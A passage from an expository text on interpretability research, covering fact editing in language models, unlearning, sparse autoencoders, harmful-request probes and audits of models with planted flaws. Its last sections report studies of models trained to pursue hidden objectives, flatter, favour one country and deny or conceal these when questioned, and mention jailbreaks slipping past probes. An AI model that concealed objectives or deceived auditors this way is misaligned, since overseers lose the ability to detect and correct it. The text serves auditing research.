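Experience seems to change how a model's explanations affect people, but the evidence is mixed on whether less experienced people benefit. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations led lay people to rely too much on a model, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. Both results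 would make sense if less experienced people relied more on the model, because they would gain more when it was right and lose more when it was wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study that deliberately varied whether a model's advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on a model when its explanations seemed very reassuring or when they were short of time. A hospital that wants explanations to catch errors would therefore need to test them on cases where the model is wrong, with clinicians working under their usual time pressure.

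## Editing facts in language models

The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural network because they could not tell what it had learned. Researchers have since found ways to experiment on the insides of much larger networks, including language models, which predict the next word of a text. In 2022, one group tried to find where a language model stores a fact and rewrite it there.

### Access to a network and access to a body

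A neural network ought to be the best case for acting on a mechanism. Anyone with a copy of it can read every weight and activation, change one of them while holding the others fixed, and run the network again on the same input, so any difference in the output comes from the change. KJ Muldoon's doctors, by contrast, could not safely sample his liver to see how many cells they had edited. A doctor who gives a patient a drug also cannot see how the same patient would have fared without it, which is why medical researchers randomly assign people to groups.

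Mistakes also do less harm in model editing than in medicine. In the heart-rhythm trial, patients died before doctors learned that the drugs were dangerous. An engineer can test an edit on thousands of questions and restore the saved weights if it goes wrong. In the earlier decision rule, both the effort of a test and the harm of a mistake are therefore small, at least until people start to rely on the edited model. But engineers can read a network's billions of weights without understanding what they do, and an experiment on one sentence may not show what the network will do with another.

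### Tracing a fact through a model

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the states layer by layer. In each layer,

new state = old state + attention + MLP.

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to give every possible next token a probability.

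Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which states matter when a model recalls a fact. One of their examples is the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The method runs the model three times:

1. The researchers give the model the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and save every state.
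2. They run the same sentence again but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. They measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, then do the same for every other state.

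*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If putting back one state raised the probability to 46%, that state would have restored about half of what the noise removed. Researchers call the general technique of copying activations from one run into another "activation patching".

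Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. Restoring states near the end of the computation also had strong effects, as expected just before the model produces its answer.

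The researchers then froze the MLPs at their noisy values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, so its effect must have passed through the MLPs above it. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. When one of these MLPs receives a representation of the Space Needle, it adds what the model has learned about the building, and attention later carries that information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

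This conclusion is about the model's stored weights, but the tracing experiment changed only temporary activations. To test the conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing the weights of one MLP.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats part of an MLP as a table in which a key retrieves a value. The key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, the table is a weight matrix *W*, and the value *Wk* represents the information retrieved about that subject.

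To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers first record the key for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several different openings to the sentence. Call it *k*\*. They then search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome", while changing as little as possible how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, they replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*),

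where *C* is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. If we multiply *Ŵ* by *k*\*, the fraction cancels and leaves exactly *v*\*. For another subject with key *k*, the formula shrinks the change by the factor (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*, which is close to zero if its key has little in common with the Eiffel Tower's. The edit should therefore move the tower and leave most other landmarks where they are.

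The editing method worked well in the first tests. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe an edited model that treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin. They also inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning (training the model further on the new fact) lowered that figure to 40.4%. Edits worked in only one direction, so changing how the model completed a sentence about the Space Needle would not change how it completed "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

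When the researchers edited different layers, the edits worked best on average in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

### Does the trace show where to edit?

Two averages can match even if the trace of a particular fact is no guide to editing it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method usually edit. The researchers edited each fact in nine different layers and scored the result as

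(*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before),

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model became certain of the new answer.

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits to a layer should score higher when the tracing effect there is stronger. In layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, edits scored slightly lower when the effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers there was almost no relationship. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

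The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks because average scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three more editing methods. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in a task designed to resemble it, in which the model had to produce the right answer from a noisy input.

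Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in the wrong layer because each layer adds to the same running state. A large enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer can store any fact. If so, finding a fact in one of these layers is little reason to edit that one. Finding where a model produces a behaviour does not by itself show where to change it. KJ's treatment is a similar case in medicine. His disease came from a faulty liver enzyme, but one of his drugs removed nitrogen from his body by a different route.

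### Two replies

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an engineer should intervene. Tracing had also correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as the place to apply ROME, which works better there on average than at other tokens.

Given this distinction, the editing results do not refute what tracing found, but successful edits do not confirm it either. If edits work in many layers, success in one of them is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there, since a poor result may only mean that the researchers chose a poor edit.

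The other reply is that causal tracing measures the wrong thing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, divide the recall of a fact into two stages. The model first retrieves what it has learned about a subject and adds it to its internal representation of that subject, then extracts the relevant part and turns it into an answer. A method that measures effects only on the answer may identify the second stage. An edit there could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the old fact inside the model, where a differently worded question might retrieve it.

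To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations in each layer. They did this for 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. In the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, the model was presumably looking up the sport. The researchers then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers and compared the result with edits guided by causal tracing, edits to the whole model, and edits to randomly chosen parts.

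Edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues. After edits to the lookup stage, the old answer was less likely to return when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question, or when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. So where an edit is made can matter if the explanation covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. But finding those steps took manual analysis, and the probes worked only because every athlete belonged to one of three sports. The researchers had to use another method for more varied facts.

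### Edits in realistic use

Early tests also made editing look more reliable than it was. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct wrong answers the models had given. One question was whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplied "Horacio" before the model had to produce the surname, even if the model had started with the wrong first name. The test also ignored anything the model wrote beyond the length of the correct answer, so a model could give the right name, then contradict it, and still pass.

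Yang and colleagues let the models write their own answers and stop by themselves. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and a fine-tuning method 61.1%. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME did better (69.1% compared with 56.0%), so neither method was better on both models.

A single edit had little effect on unrelated answers, but maintaining a model would require many edits. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10%. Yang and colleagues also cite several studies in which editing significantly damaged a model's other abilities. Their own experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

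In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested whether a new fact affected its answers to related questions. One of their 24 false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it.

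Researchers compared AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME designed to protect unrelated facts, with fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The fine-tuned model usually applied the claim to related questions and defended it when challenged. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of the claim, but the edited model answered inconsistently and abandoned the claim when challenged. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit because it changes single statements, so the researchers had to break long descriptions into short claims for it. Even a fine-tuned model could be inconsistent. One trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

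Fine-tuning on documents, which does not try to find the fact inside the model, did better than editing at changing what a model says about a subject. It takes more computation than a single edit, but it changes many related answers together.

### Removing knowledge

Engineers may also want to delete information from a model, such as someone's telephone number. Researchers call this unlearning. Where a fact is stored could matter more for unlearning than for editing, because a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. When Hase and colleagues tested erasure, they measured only how far the answer's probability fell.

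Early evidence that locating knowledge helps to remove it was weak. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that changing the parameters where researchers had located knowledge is an effective way to remove it, and concluded that the assumption does not hold. This could be because location does not matter, or because the researchers identified the wrong parameters. Comparing one localisation method with another cannot show which explanation is right, since both methods may be wrong.

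In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store information. They took 1,200 profiles of invented people from an existing collection, divided them into six groups, and trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details. In most of the model, training on a group's text could change only the 5% of weights randomly chosen for that group. They then tried to remove the information about three of the groups and keep the information about the other three.

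The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a method's changes rank a randomly chosen weight from the right set above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. When they removed email addresses from the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. Judged by the model's answers, that method had nearly succeeded, though it slightly damaged the model's general abilities. When the researchers specified where to look, a simple method scored 0.915 and did less damage.

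To test whether the addresses were gone, the researchers retrained each model to answer questions about other invented people, then asked it for each deleted address up to 200 times. Models edited with two of the existing methods revealed many addresses. Those edited with the best existing method revealed some, and those edited with the method that had been given the location revealed the fewest. For telephone and driving-licence numbers, the best existing method prevented recovery as well as the one given the location, so knowing the location was not always necessary.

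*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in two ordinary models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameters that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed it while the model was running. Directly disabling those parameters removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention components can also remove a broader capability.

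Given these results, knowing where a fact is stored is more useful for deleting it than for changing the model's answer. An engineer can change the answer by editing any of many parts of the model, but to delete the fact she has to change every part that stores it. Those parts may also store things she wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With each method, models that stored different kinds of knowledge more separately lost the target knowledge with less damage to the rest.

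Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may spread a memory over so many weights that there is no small set to edit. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so they know where it is if they later have to remove it.

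## Sparse autoencoders: explanations tested against random networks and simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool that researchers use to try to list everything a language model represents, including things they have not thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the language model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can give many of these features names that are easy to understand. To test whether the names explain the model, they have applied the method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and compared it with simpler tools.

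### From activations to named features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot simply list what each unit does. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction, meaning a pattern spread across many units, and the network adds up the directions of the concepts that are present. If *x* is the list of activations in one layer, then

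*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where each *f* is the direction of a concept and each *a* is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the *a*s are zero, because any one sentence involves few concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design, which first encodes the activations and then reconstructs them:

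*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list *z* holds one number for each feature, and each column of *D* is that feature's direction. The dictionaries are large. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, or 32 for every number in *x*, and allowed 80 to 320 of them to be active at a time.

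Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the number of active features small. Suppose *x* is (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs two features, at strengths 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7λ. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs only one feature, at strength 5, and the penalty is 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that match common patterns in the data. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features in *z*.

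The features come without names, so researchers usually collect passages that activate a feature strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the description, they give it to a model and ask it to predict which new passages activate the feature. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated it and 50 that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

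The result looks like an explanation because it seems to list the parts of a mechanism. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature named "Byzantine Empire", which is active on English, French and Spanish texts about the subject. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and changed it to produce a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so these features need not be the parts that the network itself uses.

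### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds meaningful features in a network with random weights, finding them in a trained network is weak evidence that the network learned them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the input for a word was different each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe each feature, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted which words activated it.

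In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday" and a language model can name it correctly. But the name describes only the input text, not anything the network learned to do. A method that names features equally well in trained and random networks has the same weakness as the theory of the humours, which could explain every illness.

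Features from trained and random networks differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those features stood for more abstract concepts. In random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. The researchers claim that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

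Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many other methods have the same problem. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

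The 2025 paper includes an experiment similar to the dead salmon scan. Méloux and colleagues randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was favourable, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and ask how often a copy does as well as the original. If *k* of *B* copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

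*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

The researchers used 20 copies. If the trained network beats them all, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, *p* rises to 0.095.

They tried this test on probes for three properties. Probes for the tone of a film review beat guessing at every layer of BERT but did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer, although the later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. Probes that read the location of a place from its name passed in the final layers of a small Pythia model. They call the test a very low bar, because a feature can be absent from random networks and still play no part in what the trained network does.

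Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed all the feature directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, milder version, each feature direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. They expected a fully trained autoencoder to beat all three easily if the usual measures reflect real discoveries.

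The mild version nearly matched full training. Its feature names scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training, and it did about as well when researchers used features to edit one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 compared with 0.72). But 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. With completely random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately. The measure that failed most clearly was how well a single feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text. In one setting, completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match almost any concept by chance.

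The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real networks are similar, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss a rare feature, such as one active only when a model is about to deceive someone.

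### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation reflects something the network learned, but not that it is the only explanation that fits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

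Their main example is a network with two inputs, *A* and *B*, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, and the table shows two. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both. The second checks for "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*", and accepts either.

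| *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | not both | first result | *A* without *B* | *B* without *A* | second result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two accounts reach the same result on every input through different steps. When both inputs are 0, one of the two intermediate values is 1 in the first account, while both are 0 in the second.

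Researchers use a causal test based on activation patching to choose between such accounts. Suppose someone claims that certain units hold the value of "*A* or *B*". A researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces those units' activations with their values from a run on (1, 0). If the claim is right, "*A* or *B*" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If the network does what the account predicts for every such swap, the account passes the test perfectly.

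Both accounts passed. The researchers tried only these two of the 56 possible formulas, but found 159 perfect ways to match one or the other to units in the same network. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units in each part. These parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

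When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when they trained a network to do several tasks at once, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Language models are far larger than any of these networks but also do far more tasks, so these results do not settle how many interpretations a language model would allow.

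Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. An engineer who accepts the first account of XOR could hold "not both" at 1 to make the network compute "*A* or *B*", without needing to know whether another account would also have worked. Rival explanations become a problem when they agree on every tested input but differ on the rest. This can happen with a language model but not with XOR, whose four inputs can all be tested.

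### Detecting harmful requests

A tool can also be useful for a task whether or not its features are the true parts of a network. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders, published a test of whether they were useful in this way. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers, they should already make something easier.

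The task was to recognise when a user asks a model for something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get the model to comply. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))).

Here *x* is the list of activations, and the weights *w* and constant *b* are learned from labelled examples. The team compared this linear probe with probes that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features instead of *x*. They expected the linear probe to do better on requests like those in its training data. But it might pick up accidental patterns in that data, so they thought probes using a few meaningful features might do better on unfamiliar requests.

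They trained the probes on 4,046 requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, checked them on another 1,014, and then tested them on 3,850 from different sources. This last set included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction *x̂* was also worse than one trained on *x*, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

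The team offered several possible reasons. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Or the model may have such a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. The team concluded that autoencoders seemed to be the wrong tool for this task in either case. It made research on them a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. It also recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute.

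Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tested harder versions with few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels. Autoencoder probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single task but did worse on average in every condition, and adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. A commenter on that post objected that they used the same layer for every task, which puts a probe with few features at a disadvantage if the model represents some concepts more simply in other layers.

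Peng and colleagues describe a study by Wu and others that covered 500 concepts and also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter what it writes. Asking the model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the activation of the matching feature. The Golden Gate chatbot was therefore good evidence that a feature can influence a model, but weaker evidence that anyone needs the feature to get that effect.

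### Finding what nobody specified

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can label examples and train a probe, but someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers doesn't yet have a concept to label. An autoencoder can provide a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can then check which ones predict clicks. Peng and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used autoencoders in this way on headlines and on speeches in the US Congress, where one feature stood for criticism of Congress for doing nothing. Another group looked for the concepts a language model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem.

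Google DeepMind's experience partly supports this reply. The autoencoder features helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also reveal such accidental patterns, so autoencoders may just be more convenient for finding them.

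Tests against random networks matter less for some discoveries than for others. If researchers use a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can check it on new headlines, whether or not the feature is a real part of any network. They need this check because some of the many candidates will seem to predict clicks only by chance. But a claim about how a model adds numbers concerns the network itself, so researchers have to show that the features are part of the model's computation. The 2026 results on rare features also suggest that their list of features may be far from complete.

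### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often observe a correlation in a network's activations and then describe it in words that imply a cause. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification to separate three kinds of question, and illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

A probe measures association. If the activations *h* in some layer help to predict whether the model refuses, then *P*(refusal | *h*) differs from *P*(refusal). This is evidence that someone can read refusal from that layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal. Suppose an early layer detects a dangerous request and passes this information along two routes, one leading to the refusal and the other to the activations that the probe reads. The probe could then predict every refusal correctly, even though changing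 those activations would not affect whether the model refuses. Extra heartbeats may have predicted sudden death in the same way, because a damaged heart caused both.

To learn what an intervention does, researchers have to set the activations to a new value *h*′ and see whether *P*(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) differs from the usual rate. If it does, they can claim that this change affects refusal on the kinds of requests they tested, but not yet that it will work against a new jailbreak. Nor can they claim to have found *the* mechanism of refusal, since a change elsewhere might work as well. Steering provides this kind of evidence and lets people control the behaviour, but the pattern they add may combine several concepts, and the model may not normally use it.

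The third kind of question is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request that it answered if an activation had been different. An engineer can test this by rerunning the request with the activation changed. But to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger, she has to change only its representation of danger. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, because nobody knows exactly which activations correspond to the concept.

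By this classification, an autoencoder's feature names are evidence of association, because they predict which texts activate a feature. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may not mean causally. Joshi and colleagues present it more as a sign of unsettled vocabulary than of unreliable findings.

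The evidence someone needs depends on what they plan to do. A very accurate probe shows an association, which is enough to justify an alarm that sends suspicious requests to a human reviewer, provided that the association holds for the requests the alarm will receive. Changing a model's activations to make it refuse more often requires evidence from intervention, which a probe does not provide.

Later in 2025, Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, and others went further and proposed judging interpretability by success on practical tasks chosen to stand in for an ultimate goal, according to Joshi and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail at the ultimate goal. Surrogate outcomes in medicine have the same problem. DeepMind's linear probes also worked on two new jailbreaks,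 although nobody knew exactly what the probes were detecting. That is good evidence for using them against similar jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about the probe and searches for a request that gets past it.

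## Audits of models with a planted flaw

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot directly check how many a sparse autoencoder has missed. An audit with a planted flaw avoids this problem because one group trains the flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Researchers can then compare how often auditors succeed with and without a tool, much as a trial compares patients with and without a drug. These comparisons can show whether auditors find more by looking inside a model or by questioning it.

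### A hidden objective

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in March 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even when people would prefer a different answer. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught Claude that these graders had 52 biases, all invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to conceal its objective when anyone asked.

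Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The failure of the one team without access to the weights and data is weak evidence that auditors need to look inside a model. The successful teams had both, so the result does not show which of the two mattered. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

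Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active when the model's reasoning involved its objective, even during innocent conversations. A simpler method, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, also worked. The model had learned to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant, so the user messages it generated sometimes revealed it. This method requires unusual control over the format of a conversation, but it doesn't require reading the model's activations.

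### Automated auditors

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built agents, which are language models that use tools and plan their own steps, to run audits repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to keep pursuing its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

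The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. In one case, the tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking the model questions. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so it may do worse on other models.

Another of Anthropic's agents works only by holding conversations, hundreds at a time. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review many suspicious transcripts. That figure is not comparable with the 42% because the flaws were different.

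### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the same models. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word, others to follow an instruction in code, and others to answer as if the user were a particular gender. All the models learned to deny or withhold their secret. The researchers told a small language model what kind of secret to look for and asked it to guess.

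When this auditor read ordinary conversations, its guesses usually improved if it also received words or features extracted from the model's activations. The same kind of information from the original model, before it learned the secret, helped little or not at all. This comparison is a useful control, similar to testing a method on a random network.

Questioning worked better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The best methods were making the model write as the user and supplying the first words of its answer, such as "My secret is", for it to continue. These succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but almost no method worked for the secret word. Methods that examined the model's internals also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no sign of it.

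### Fifty-six flawed models

In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods, and the harsher method also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, then made ten guesses, and a single correct guess counted as success.

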